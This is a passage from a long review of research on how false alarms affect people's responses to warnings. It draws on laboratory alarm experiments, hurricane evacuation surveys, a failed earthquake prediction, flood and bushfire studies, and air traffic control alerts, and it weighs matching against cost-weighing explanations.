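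The last row of the table shows the cost of probability matching, which is higher than that of the best policy in both columns. Each extra alarm a person answers changes the average cost by the same amount, so if answering one lowers the cost, answering all of them lowers it most. People who weigh costs correctly should therefore answer every alarm or none, unless something else helps them tell true alarms from false ones.

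This view also implies that many false alarms should not change how people respond. If reliability drops from 90% to 30%, someone with a threshold of 5% should keep responding to every alarm, while someone with a threshold of 50% should stop responding altogether. Breznitz's account and probability matching both imply a more gradual decline in responding.

The threshold doubles if sheltering prevents only half the loss, and it is lower for someone who dreads a large loss more than the expected loss would justify. To apply it, people have to know roughly how reliable the alarm is and what is at stake. Manzey and colleagues point out that people deciding under uncertainty rarely make such calculations and mostly use rules of thumb.

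### Quick and slow responses

Getty and colleagues tested whether people behave this way in a preliminary laboratory experiment in 1995. Participants did a tracking task while receiving warnings, and the experimenters varied the share of warnings that were true. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. Participants could respond to a warning at once and risk their tracking score, or keep tracking first and lose points if the warning was true.

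Most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow when only 25% were. At middle-to-low reliabilities, response times formed a fast and a slow cluster. This pattern fits a choice between two strategies better than a steady loss of trust, which should slow responses gradually. It also doesn't look much like matching, since a matcher would respond quickly to only 39% of warnings when 39% were true. Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs.

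This is good evidence that people can find a sensible threshold when the stakes are explicit and they are paid for doing so. But the experiment measured how fast people responded, and a slower response doesn't mean that someone ignored the warning. It also shows only that behaviour changed somewhere between 25% and 39% under one set of payoffs. To show that the costs determined where the change occurred, an experimenter would have to vary them and see whether behaviour then changes at a different percentage.

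### Changing the cost but not the record

The cleanest test would keep an alarm's reliability at 25% and the loss from a miss at 20, while raising the cost of responding from 1 to 10. People who weigh costs should go from answering nearly every alarm to answering almost none, while people who match their response rate to the alarm's reliability should answer a quarter of them in both conditions.

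Experiments that vary how busy people are come fairly close to testing this view, because busy people must take attention away from other work to answer an alarm. In Bustamante and Bliss's engine-alarm experiment, people responded less during busy periods, as one would expect if they weigh what they give up by responding against the harm of a miss. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, extra workload also affected how people dealt with alarms they could check, but making each check more laborious did not. Perhaps the added effort was too small to matter.

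The response rate fits this view less well. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, the scoring for the engine task made every alarm worth checking, but the students checked only about half. They may have skipped the others to avoid losing points on their other tasks, though it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

There is also evidence that people respond to warnings they should ignore. Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which some warnings carried no information about the danger. Participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they were still responding to the uninformative ones at the end. These were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with information needed for the task. Someone who was only comparing costs would have ignored them wherever they appeared.

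Defenders of the cost-weighing view can nearly always rescue it by assuming that people care about something the experimenter did not pay for, such as avoiding misses when they respond too often or avoiding interruptions when they respond too seldom. These explanations may be true, but the view makes a definite prediction only if researchers measure such costs separately instead of inferring them from the responses. Meyer himself listed features of the task and of the person as influences on how people respond, separate from payoffs and probabilities.

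### Do false alarms also weaken trust in silence?

The same threshold, *C*/*L*, applies when the alarm is silent, so a person should then do nothing as long as the remaining chance of danger is below it. An alarm is therefore worth following only if the threshold lies between the chance of danger when the alarm is silent and the chance when it sounds.

The warning light in Manzey's simulated chemical plant is an example. When 5% of containers are faulty, the chance of a fault is about 10% when the light is red and 2% when it is green. An operator whose threshold for acting is a 5% chance of a fault should respond to every red light, even though nine in ten are false alarms, and should not act when the light is green. If 18% of containers are faulty, the chances rise to 30% and 7%. The same operator should then act whatever the light shows, so the light is no longer useful to them, even though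 its alarms are three times as likely to be correct.

To decide what to do about an alarm, people need to know how often alarms are true, and the number of missed events is irrelevant. To decide what to do during silence, they need to know how often silence is safe. Meyer therefore claims that false alarms should affect compliance and missed events should affect reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the claim in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students keep a drifting target under control with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which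 kind of error to expect.

Misses had the effect Meyer expected. Students whose alert missed some failures still answered it in about 0.4 seconds when it sounded, as fast as those with the perfect alert. But their tracking got worse while the alert was silent, because they had to watch the gauge themselves.

False alarms had more effect than Meyer expected. Students whose alert gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to answer a true one, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Their tracking was also poor before any alert had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the group with missed events and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. Their alert never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded, but they evidently kept looking at the gauge.

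Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons. The extra alerts may have been distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is faulty. Or the students may have been checking the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert faster, although they judged it more slowly.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, removed some of these differences. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. A red or green light before every grid indicated whether the digit was there, so a false alarm was no more conspicuous than a miss. After each trial, the screen showed whether the student's own answer had been right.

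The students trusted the red light equally whether the green light was right 75% or 95% of the time. But their trust in the green light depended on the red one. They relied on the green light when the red light was right 95% of the time, but not at all when the red light was right only 75% of the time, even though the green light was right 90% of the time in both groups. So Meyer helped show that his distinction holds in only one direction, because false alarms damage reliance but missed events don't seem to affect compliance.

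The result makes a simple explanation based on distraction or conspicuousness less likely. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any fault in the system makes them unwilling to relax. But the scoring penalized both mistakes equally, since a correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. Under that scoring, following a light is the better choice if it is right more than half the time, and both lights were well above that level in every group. Yet the students distinguished the pictures less accurately than they would have by ignoring the pictures and copying the lights.

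False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, gave students in a simulated cockpit an alarm for engine failures that sometimes missed them. Even an alarm that caught only 69% of failures helped the students detect more than they could without one, but they had to give the gauges more attention and did relatively worse on another task. In the cockpit experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved the pilots' accuracy and their performance on other work. About 72% of those alerts were true, compared with 56% for the false-alarm group in Dixon's experiment, which may be why the false alarms did less harm.

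When an alarm is often false, people respond to it more slowly, as they should if checking is worthwhile, but they also stop trusting its silence as a sign that they are safe. This is a problem for the view that people weigh costs, because they don't seem to judge silence by how often it has been right.

### Paying for a warning

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested whether people weigh these two costs, using real money and no competing tasks. Their 207 participants, most of them students at the University of Arkansas, started with $25. In each round a computer drew a ball, and a black ball meant losing $20 unless the participant had paid $5 for protection. Someone who cared only about the average payoff should have paid whenever the chance of a black ball was above 25%.

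Participants first decided using only the stated chance of a black ball, without a warning. About one in seven bought protection when the chance was 10%, and about two-thirds did when it was 30%. The increase was gradual largely because people had different thresholds. About 70% of participants switched at most once, from not paying to paying, as the chance rose. Most of the others broke this pattern at only one step. The experimenters presented the chances in rising order, which probably made it easier to be consistent.

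Next, the participants received a hint about the ball from one member of a group of "gremlins". Honest gremlins told the truth, others always said "black", and the rest always said "white". Participants knew who was in the group but not which gremlin had spoken. A group with four honest gremlins and one that always said "black" worked like an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 20% and no missed events.

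| Errors the group could make | Chance of black after "black" | Bought protection after "black" | Chance of black after "white" | Bought protection after "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% | 0% | 5% |
| Missed events only | 100% | 86% | 12% | 24% |
| False alarms only | 51% | 81% | 0% | 28% |
| Both | 54% | 88% | 11% | 41% |

The chances in the table are averages over several groups of gremlins. After a warning, participants bought protection almost as often when the warning had about a 50% chance of being true as when it was certain to be true. A threshold of 25% implies roughly this result, whereas matching implies that only about half would have paid in the first case. On its own, the result could also mean that people simply did what the gremlin told them.

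Their reaction to "white" rules that out. If a group's only dishonest members always say "black", a gremlin who says "white" must be honest, and the ball is certainly white. Even so, 28% of participants paid $5 to protect themselves from a loss that could not happen. When asked for the chance of a black ball in this situation, they gave an average of 21%. Their average was lower, about 17%, after a "white" from a group that could miss a black ball.

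False alarms made participants distrust an all-clear, as Dixon and Wiczorek also found, even though this experiment removed most of the suspected causes. No alarm interrupted participants, they did not have to learn the error rates from experience, and they had no gauge to watch. Ugarov and colleagues think many participants lumped the two kinds of error together and considered only how many gremlins were dishonest. When asked to explain their choices, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. One had bought protection whenever the group included even one liar of either kind.

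In the last part of the experiment, participants said how much they would pay for a hint before receiving it. The value of a warning is the average loss it saves. If the chance of a black ball is 10%, someone without a warning should go unprotected and will lose $2 on average. With a perfect warning they would buy protection one time in ten, at an average cost of $0.50, so the warning is worth $1.50. If it also gives a false alarm on 20% of safe occasions, it will sound 28% of the time. Protection then costs $1.40 on average, and the warning is worth only $0.60. The same calculation gives the other values:

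| Chance of a black ball | Perfect warning | 20% false-alarm rate, no misses | 20% of events missed, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

When the danger is rare, false alarms should lower the price people offer for a warning much more than misses do, because there are many more safe occasions on which a false alarm can happen. When the danger is common, misses should matter more. But participants reduced their offers by about the same amount for either kind of error, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was 10% or 20%, they overpaid by about 60 cents on average for warnings whose only fault was false alarms.

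Differences in people's attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern. Ugarov and colleagues concede that risk attitudes and distorted views of probability could together make the two reductions equal by coincidence, but neither would lead anyone to insure when they knew the ball was white.

The experiment supports the cost-weighing view in one respect, since most participants were more likely to buy protection when they believed the danger was greater, and few were wildly inconsistent about it. It counts against the view in another, because many misjudged the chance of danger that a given warning implied. Those misjudgments don't fully explain the results, because false alarms still made people buy needless protection after "white" when the analysis took their stated beliefs into account. An engineer who knows an alarm's true reliability and the costs on both sides could therefore predict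 responses to the alarm fairly well, but would expect people to trust its silence more than they do.

The overpayment may also help explain why people own bad alarms. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that a smoke alarm that never misses a fire can seem a good purchase at first but a much worse one after a year of false alarms, when its owner may have started to ignore it. Their participants never lived with the warnings they bid for, so testing this would require studying people who do.

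## The view that false alarms do little harm outside the laboratory

Many disaster researchers regard the cry-wolf effect as largely a myth and think officials believe in it most. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) cites a study of emergency managers who said false alarms had not reduced their own confidence in warnings but expected them to reduce the public's. This belief makes some managers reluctant to issue warnings.

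Researchers who call the false alarm effect a myth often claim less than that word suggests. As Mackie points out, the disaster researcher John Sorensen called it a myth in 1993 but explained that false alarms do not *always* weaken warnings, which implies that they sometimes do. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, at first thought the effect was weak, but three years later, writing about flu pandemics, he considered it a huge problem.

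### Two hurricanes in one summer

Much of the case rests on two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha in July and Fran in September. Each seemed to be heading for South Carolina, and each time the governor ordered people to leave the coast, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina.

For *Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops, less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. They found that 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. If these figures all cover the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and evacuated for Fran, and about 3% did the opposite.

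About a third said they would leave for another hurricane, 21% said they would not, and 48% said it would depend, mostly on the storm's strength and path. Only a few of those who said they would not leave mentioned the storms that had missed. Most of them thought their homes were safe, and 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran. Dow and Cutter concluded that "crying wolf" played only a minor role.

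But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people would probably have left for it anyway, and perhaps even more would have left if Bertha had not been a false alarm. Testing this requires a comparison with similar people for whom Bertha was a true alarm, and some of them lived across the state line. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) reports telephone interviews conducted in January 1997 with 815 residents of the two states.

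| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Left home for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left home for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

People who had left because of a false alarm were almost as likely to leave again as people who had fled a real hurricane. This is the best evidence from the two storms that one false alarm does little harm. But only about 126 of the South Carolinians and 160 of the North Carolinians had left for Bertha, so the true gap could be as large as about nine points, rather than the two Baker found. Firmer orders in the second storm may also have hidden some loss of trust. Between the storms, the share of people who understood that they *had* to leave rose from 29% to 44% in South Carolina and from 28% to 37%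 in North Carolina.

Dow and Cutter did report that officials had lost credibility. Their respondents considered the media the most reliable source; 15–18% named the Weather Channel, and only 6–8% named the governor's office. Dow and Cutter had no survey from before Bertha, so they could not tell whether the false alarms caused the loss of credibility. If they did, people trusted officials less but behaved much the same, which is consistent with Breznitz's distinction between fear and protective action.

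The two surveys gave different results on how much influence officials have. In Dow and Cutter's sample, less than 2% of those who said "it depends" would base their decision on an official order. But when Baker asked South Carolinians why they had evacuated for Hurricane Fran, 48% cited advice or orders from elected officials, the most common reason. When no storm is coming, people may underestimate how much an order would influence them.

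An earlier review by Baker is consistent with his survey. According to *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006), the review covered at least twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989 and concluded that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily will still evacuate the next time.

### More recent hurricanes

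More recent storms have not produced as clean a comparison. Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, evacuated its coast in 2018 for Hurricane Florence, which came ashore in North Carolina. A year later, between 15% and 40% of residents in the county's evacuation zones had left by the evening Dorian arrived, according to the county's emergency coordinator, quoted in SCETV's *Complacency isn't only reason people don't evacuate hurricanes*. For Fran, Baker found that 66% of residents nearest the sea and 48% in the rest of the ordered zone left, in an area covering the county and its surroundings.

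A cry-wolf effect could produce such a drop, but so could differences between the storms or in how the figures were collected. The Dorian figure is an official's estimate, while the Fran figures come from interviews. Florence was also not a false alarm for everyone, since it caused severe river flooding inland.

Many Floridians evacuated for Hurricane Milton in 2024, but this can't show that an earlier false alarm had no effect on them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton's devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024), the physician Satchit Balsari put evacuation at 80–90% in some key areas, mostly mandatory zones on the coast, and at 45–50% further inland. Some of these people had also left for Hurricane Ian in 2022, which was expected near Tampa Bay but struck further south. However, Hurricane Helene had flooded parts of the same coast two weeks before Milton, so many residents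 had just seen a warning come true.

### An earthquake that never came

The clearest field evidence of a cry-wolf effect comes from a failed earthquake prediction. Iben Browning, a climate consultant, predicted a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, for about 3 December 1990. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but it received enormous publicity. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major questioned a panel of residents. According to a summary of the study by Mileti and colleagues, after the date passed without a major earthquake, 46.7% said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7% said they would pay more. Atwood and Major thought the mass media had contributed substantially to the effect but escaped the blame.

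This result contradicts the claim that the effect disappears outside the laboratory, but how far it applies to official warnings is less clear. Browning had little scientific support, so it would be sensible to pay less attention to the next person like him. Also, when an earthquake prediction fails, there is no damage to see, whereas South Carolinians could see on television that Fran was wrecking houses in the next state.

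Some earthquake warnings give no deadline, but people may set their own and count the warning as false once that date passes. Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980), in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, followed public opinion for 21 months after scientists announced that land along a major fault had risen. The scientists gave no date for an earthquake, but more than two-fifths of respondents at first expected a damaging one within a year.

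Turner and colleagues distinguished two reactions that people could then have. They might lose their sense of urgency but still believe that an earthquake will come one day, in which case they could respond to a new and more urgent warning. Or they might decide that the scientists don't know what they are talking about, and dismiss the urgent warning too. Only the second reaction is a cry-wolf effect in the full sense, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the first by asking people in a survey whether they are "less concerned".

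### Floods, fires and rainstorms

Barnes analysed 419 replies to a postal survey of people living in or beside floodplains in Denver. Of the respondents, 78% would prefer more flash-flood warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and 77% disagreed that one or two such errors would reduce their confidence in future warnings. She took this as strong evidence against the conventional wisdom.

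The same figures can also be read as evidence that false alarms do harm. Almost a quarter of respondents, and nearly a third of those aged 18 to 35, expected to lose confidence after only one or two errors. The survey did not ask about five or ten errors. The response rate was 16.5%, and people who have stopped caring about flood warnings are probably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about them.

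Surveys elsewhere also find a minority of people who trust warnings less after false alarms. Horizon Research's *Will you believe official warnings in future?* (2017) found that between 8% and 11% of adults in New Zealand said recent warnings about storms and tsunamis had made them less likely to believe future ones. *Rainstorm Warning Information in Beijing*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), reports a false-alarm effect among the city's residents.

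The view that false alarms do little harm may hold less well for bushfires than for floods. Australians hear about the danger of bushfires every year, but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, argues that studies dismissing the cry-wolf effect had looked mostly at dangers that arrive quickly, and that people may respond differently to a threat that lasts for months. She held two rounds of interviews in fire-prone communities, built a questionnaire from them, and used it to track residents through the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012.

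She found that what she calls warning fatigue has five parts: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Her results also suggested that people might already be tired of hearing about bushfires when the season's first official warnings came out, because the media had discussed them all winter. If so, people could stop paying attention to an agency's warnings even if it had never issued a false alarm, and counting its errors would not predict how they respond.

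### Real alerts in air traffic control

When a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close, it alerts an air traffic controller, who can order one of them to change course. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts, using radar records of what controllers did instead of survey answers. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

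Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but this does not appear to be a cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts at five facilities and also found that more false alerts were not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

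Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts studied. Many of those alerts were very brief, so a simple count of responses would have been misleading.

The matching view has difficulty explaining this result. Alerts were true 72% of the time at the best centre and 42% at the worst, so controllers who matched their response rate to those figures would have answered far fewer true alerts at the worst centre. But controllers, like drivers, can see the traffic, so they may have been able to tell which alerts were true. The result fits more easily with the view that people weigh the effort of responding against the harm of missing a true alert, because a glance at the screen takes little effort and a collision could kill hundreds of people.

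Professionals may give up on an alarm once enough of its alerts are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over eleven months, of which experts judged 313 false. In 229 cases, the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because the aircraft's radar and satellite-based positions did not match. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, but 7 simply suppressed the alerts. No incidents occurred, perhaps because other, more accurate alerts gave earlier notice of conflicts, but the controllers also had very few chances to miss a true alert, since there were only two.

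### Why real warnings might keep their force

Disaster researchers offer several reasons why people outside the laboratory might forgive a false alarm, including that they can often see why it happened. When a hurricane turns north, for example, people know the storm was real, and Barnes prefers to call Bertha and Fran close calls for South Carolina rather than false alarms. A study she cites found that after a false alarm about a dam failure in California in 2000, residents were frustrated but no less willing to respond, and some had learned what to do next time. Turner and colleagues likewise suggested that repeated warnings could serve as rehearsals. Participants in Breznitz's experiments could not see why the threat failed to arrive and had no response to practise.

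People may also prefer too many warnings to too few. For *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) put up posters at two open days of the German weather service. The posters described leisure plans and forecasts that turned out wrong. Visitors graded each forecast from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient), casting 1,424 votes. In the false-alarm cases, people cancelled their plans because of the forecast, and the weather was better than predicted. In the missed-event cases, they kept their plans, and the weather was worse than predicted.

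| What the forecast got wrong | Average grade, false alarm | Average grade, missed event |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Whether rain would be continuous | 3.46 | 4.35 |

Missed events got a worse grade than false alarms every time, averaging 3.85 against 3.36 (higher is worse). The visitors were probably more interested in weather than most people, and Sauter and Wapler say the sample may not be representative. A larger problem is that people's grades for past forecasts don't show whether they will believe the next one. A family can be glad that the weather service errs on the side of caution and still discount its warnings for that reason.

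A third explanation is that people rarely act on a warning alone. Mackie describes people checking the temperature, the wind and the horizon, and calling their neighbours. If these checks work, a history of false alarms may lead people to check more carefully rather than ignore the danger. But checking takes time, and people have far more of it when a hurricane is two days away than before a flash flood.

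Finally, people may decide whether to leave mostly by how unsafe they think their home is. In Baker's survey, 66% of South Carolinians who thought their home would be unsafe in a hurricane with 125 mph winds evacuated for Hurricane Fran, compared with 29% of those who thought it would be safe. Someone in a mobile home by the beach has the same reason to leave even if the last storm missed.

Trust in the source also affects what people do, so exposure can't fully explain their response to warnings. Elisa Long and her co-authors used smartphone locations to see who left home during hurricanes, counting anyone who spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres away. Residents of precincts with a higher share of Trump voters were less likely to evacuate, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The difference held even between similar people living a quarter of a mile apart, and it was much smaller before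 prominent commentators began to play down hurricane warnings, according to Popular Science's *Political rhetoric may impact your hurricane preparedness*. Such neighbours face almost the same storms and have heard almost the same false alarms, so distrust can keep people at home even if it doesn't come from past false alarms.

### Intentions, memories and small samples

The main weakness of this research is that much of it relies on what people say they would do or remember doing. People can easily say that a false alarm wouldn't bother them, and Barnes warns that their behaviour may differ from their answers. The same objection applies to Atwood and Major's evidence for the opposing view, since their respondents were also predicting how they would react.

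The people interviewed have also chosen to live on a coast or a floodplain. Those who found repeated evacuations unbearable may have moved away, and those who remain may be unusually relaxed about the danger or the warnings. Baker found that people who had lived longer on the Carolina coast were less likely to evacuate for Hurricane Fran. A cry-wolf effect could explain this, since long-standing residents have been through more false alarms. But they have also survived more storms at home, and his earlier review found length of residence was generally a poor predictor of evacuation.

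Defenders of the view can answer some of these objections. Baker asked people what they had done, not what they intended to do, and few people forget within four months whether they fled a hurricane. The radar tracks don't depend on memory. People did choose where to live, but those who stay on the coast will receive the next warning, so emergency managers need to know how they respond.

The objection that the samples are small is harder to answer. Baker's figures make it unlikely that a false alarm kept a fifth of earlier evacuees at home the next time, but they don't rule out a drop in evacuation of several percentage points, which could mean thousands of people on a crowded coast. They also concern a single false alarm, whereas participants in laboratory experiments hear dozens.

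The town of Carnation, Washington, which lies below a dam, has had a series of false sirens. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident said that if the siren sounded again she would wait to find out whether it was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. The mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground each time the alarm sounded and found that "nobody's coming up".

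## Do individuals match, or only group averages?

Suppose ten people hear an alarm that is right half the time. Four always answer it, four never do, and two answer it half the time. The average response rate is 50%, as matching predicts, but only two of the ten are matching. The other eight behave as the cost-weighing view predicts, with response thresholds below 50% for those who always answer and above 50% for those who never do.

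The spread of individual rates can distinguish the two views, which the average alone can't do. If all ten people matched, their rates would cluster near 50%. Here they cluster at 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled results from experiments in which people handled alarms alongside another task, and found that people followed alarms more often when the alarms were more reliable. But he pooled averages, which don't show whether individuals match, and he notes that analyzing individuals would require the raw data.

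### Sorting people one by one

Manzey and colleagues looked at individuals in the first of their chemical-plant experiments. They divided 56 students into five groups, whose alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The students did subtractions to order chemicals while a red or green light signalled whether each passing container needed rework. They had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it go, and could not check whether the light was right.

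After the practice round with the buzzer, the students saw a table of how often the lights had been right and wrong. They worked through two blocks of 100 containers without feedback. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order. They were paid €7, plus up to €8 depending on their points.

Under this scoring, the response threshold is 50%. When exactly half of the alarms are true, all strategies earn the same from them, though ignoring them leaves more time for the subtractions.

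In the second block, the group averages looked like nearly ideal matching when alarms were right half the time or less. For example, the group with 10% reliability answered about 16% of its alarms. Students in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of theirs.

Manzey and colleagues then classified each student by how they responded to alarms in the second block. Students who answered at least 90% of alarms, or ignored at least 90%, counted as extreme responders, and the rest counted as mixed. For the three lower reliabilities, the researchers report the totals, and the numbers in each group can be worked out from their statistical tests.

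| Alarm reliability | Students | Ignored nearly all alarms | Mixed | Answered nearly all alarms | Average response rate of mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% and 90% | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 84% (at 70%) |

Of the 56 students, 35 either answered nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all of them. Alarms were right half the time or less for 35 students (not the same 35), of whom 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 3 answered nearly all, and 16 answered some and ignored others. In the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time, the average response rate was 16%, and about half of that came from one student who answered nearly every alarm.

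The mixers didn't quite match either. In every group, their average response rate was 10 to 17 percentage points above the alarm's reliability. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise. With an alarm that was right 30% of the time, answering 47% of alarms at random would earn only about 5 points per 100 alarms, compared with 32 for true matching and 80 for ignoring them all.

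The mixers' average was statistically compatible with matching only in the 30% group, and that is weak evidence that individuals match. The group had five mixers, and the test result implies that their individual rates had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Some probably answered far more than 30% of alarms and others fewer, so even the mixers' average may describe hardly any of them.

A person's own average can mislead in the same way. Schuler points out that someone who answers every alarm at first and later stops answering them would be counted as mixing responses, despite never having done so. This is less of a concern in the second block, when the students had already dealt with 200 containers, but it could still apply to a few of them.

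Responses to green lights are further evidence against matching. In the group with 50% reliability, 14% of the containers with a green light were faulty, so a matcher would have reworked about 14% of them. All twelve students reworked 10% or fewer. In the group with 70% reliability, 28% of the containers with a green light were faulty, but the students still reworked fewer than 10% of them on average.

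However, the count of 35 extreme responders overstates the evidence against matching. A perfect matcher ignores 90% of alarms when 10% are right and responds to 90% when 90% are right, and so counts as an extreme responder in both groups. Manzey and colleagues predicted extreme responding in those two groups on the assumption that people match. The 34 students in the three middle groups are a fairer test, and about half of them were extreme responders.

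### Why Bliss counted so many matchers

Half is still far more than the roughly 10% of extreme responders that Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*. Part of the gap may come from how extreme responding was defined. Bliss described it as an all-or-none strategy, while Manzey and colleagues allowed exceptions for up to a tenth of alarms. Someone who means to answer every alarm, but has a 3% chance of being too busy each time, has only about a 22% chance of answering 50 in a row. This person would usually be classed as a matcher under a strict all-or-none rule, but almost certainly as an extreme responder under the 90% rule.

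Whether people can check alarms seems to matter too. In 2003 Bliss reviewed seven of his earlier studies, classifying people as extreme if they answered every alarm or none. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, extreme responders made up 0% to 12% of participants in studies where people could check whether an alarm was true, and up to 52% where they couldn't. The alarms were right 50% to 75% of the time, so the review doesn't cover systems whose alarms are mostly false, which are common in real life.

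Checking can also look like matching. A person who checks every alarm and acts only on the true ones will act on 30% of alarms when 30% are true. Their response rate equals the alarm's reliability, but they are not guessing in proportion to it. Bliss's original figure of 10% is within the range he later found for alarms people could check. If his students had some way to tell true alarms from false ones, part of their apparent matching may have been good judgement.

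The comparison in the 2003 review doesn't isolate the effect of checking, though, because according to Schuler, the participants who couldn't check individual alarms were told how reliable the alarms were overall. This could also have pushed them to an extreme, since it is easier to decide to always or never respond when the odds are known. The students in the chemical plant were also told the odds and couldn't check the alarms.

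*Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, by Schuler and Yang, reports an experiment with 41 students that suggests neither condition is necessary. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated aid warned of people hidden in drone photographs. Over 100 rounds, the aid gave 30 alarms, of which 21 were true. Nobody told the students how reliable it was. They could check the photographs themselves, but they had to leave the joystick task briefly to do so.

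Schuler and Yang measured how often students followed an alarm blindly, meaning they reported a threat without looking. The average rose from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last, moving towards the 70% that matching predicts. Over the same period, the number of students who blindly followed either more than 90% or less than 10% of alarms rose from 23 to 31. In the last quarter, these students were split almost evenly between the two extremes.

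Each quarter contained only seven or eight alarms, so a few matchers would reach an extreme by chance. Someone who follows each alarm with a probability of 70% has about a 7% chance of following all of them, so about three people in a group of 41 would do so. The actual number was 15 or 16. The standard deviation in the last quarter was 46 points, while chance would produce about 17 among matchers.

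These extremes differ from those in the chemical plant because a student who almost never followed an alarm blindly may still have responded to every one by looking at the photographs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an average close to matching can hide two very different habits, but it doesn't show that half the students had stopped paying attention to the alarms.

The points lost by checking may explain why so many students settled on a fixed habit. In a later version of the game with 125 participants, Schuler calculated that looking at the photographs lowered the joystick score by about four points. A right answer about a threat earned at most five points. A student who chooses the likelier answer without looking is wrong at most half the time, so looking gains at most 2.5 points on average. The best policy was therefore to follow every alarm if more than half were true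 and ignore every alarm otherwise. Schuler reports that participants moved towards this policy as they gained experience.

Practice is thus another possible reason for the difference from Bliss's result. In the chemical plant, too, the averages became more extreme from the first block to the second. Students who have handled only a few dozen alarms may still be trying different responses, so averaging over that period will show a lot of mixing.

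The payoffs probably also mattered. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring was unusually transparent and penalized a miss no more than a false alarm, which may have encouraged students to ignore alarms that were right half the time. On the cost-weighing view, a heavier penalty for misses should make people who ignore every alarm switch to answering every alarm, without making anyone match.

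The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell how much each explanation contributes. But the 90% figure seems to be a poor predictor of what people do once they know an alarm well and can't check it. In that situation, about half choose a fixed policy, and the rest answer the alarm somewhat more often than matching predicts.

### When some people stop listening

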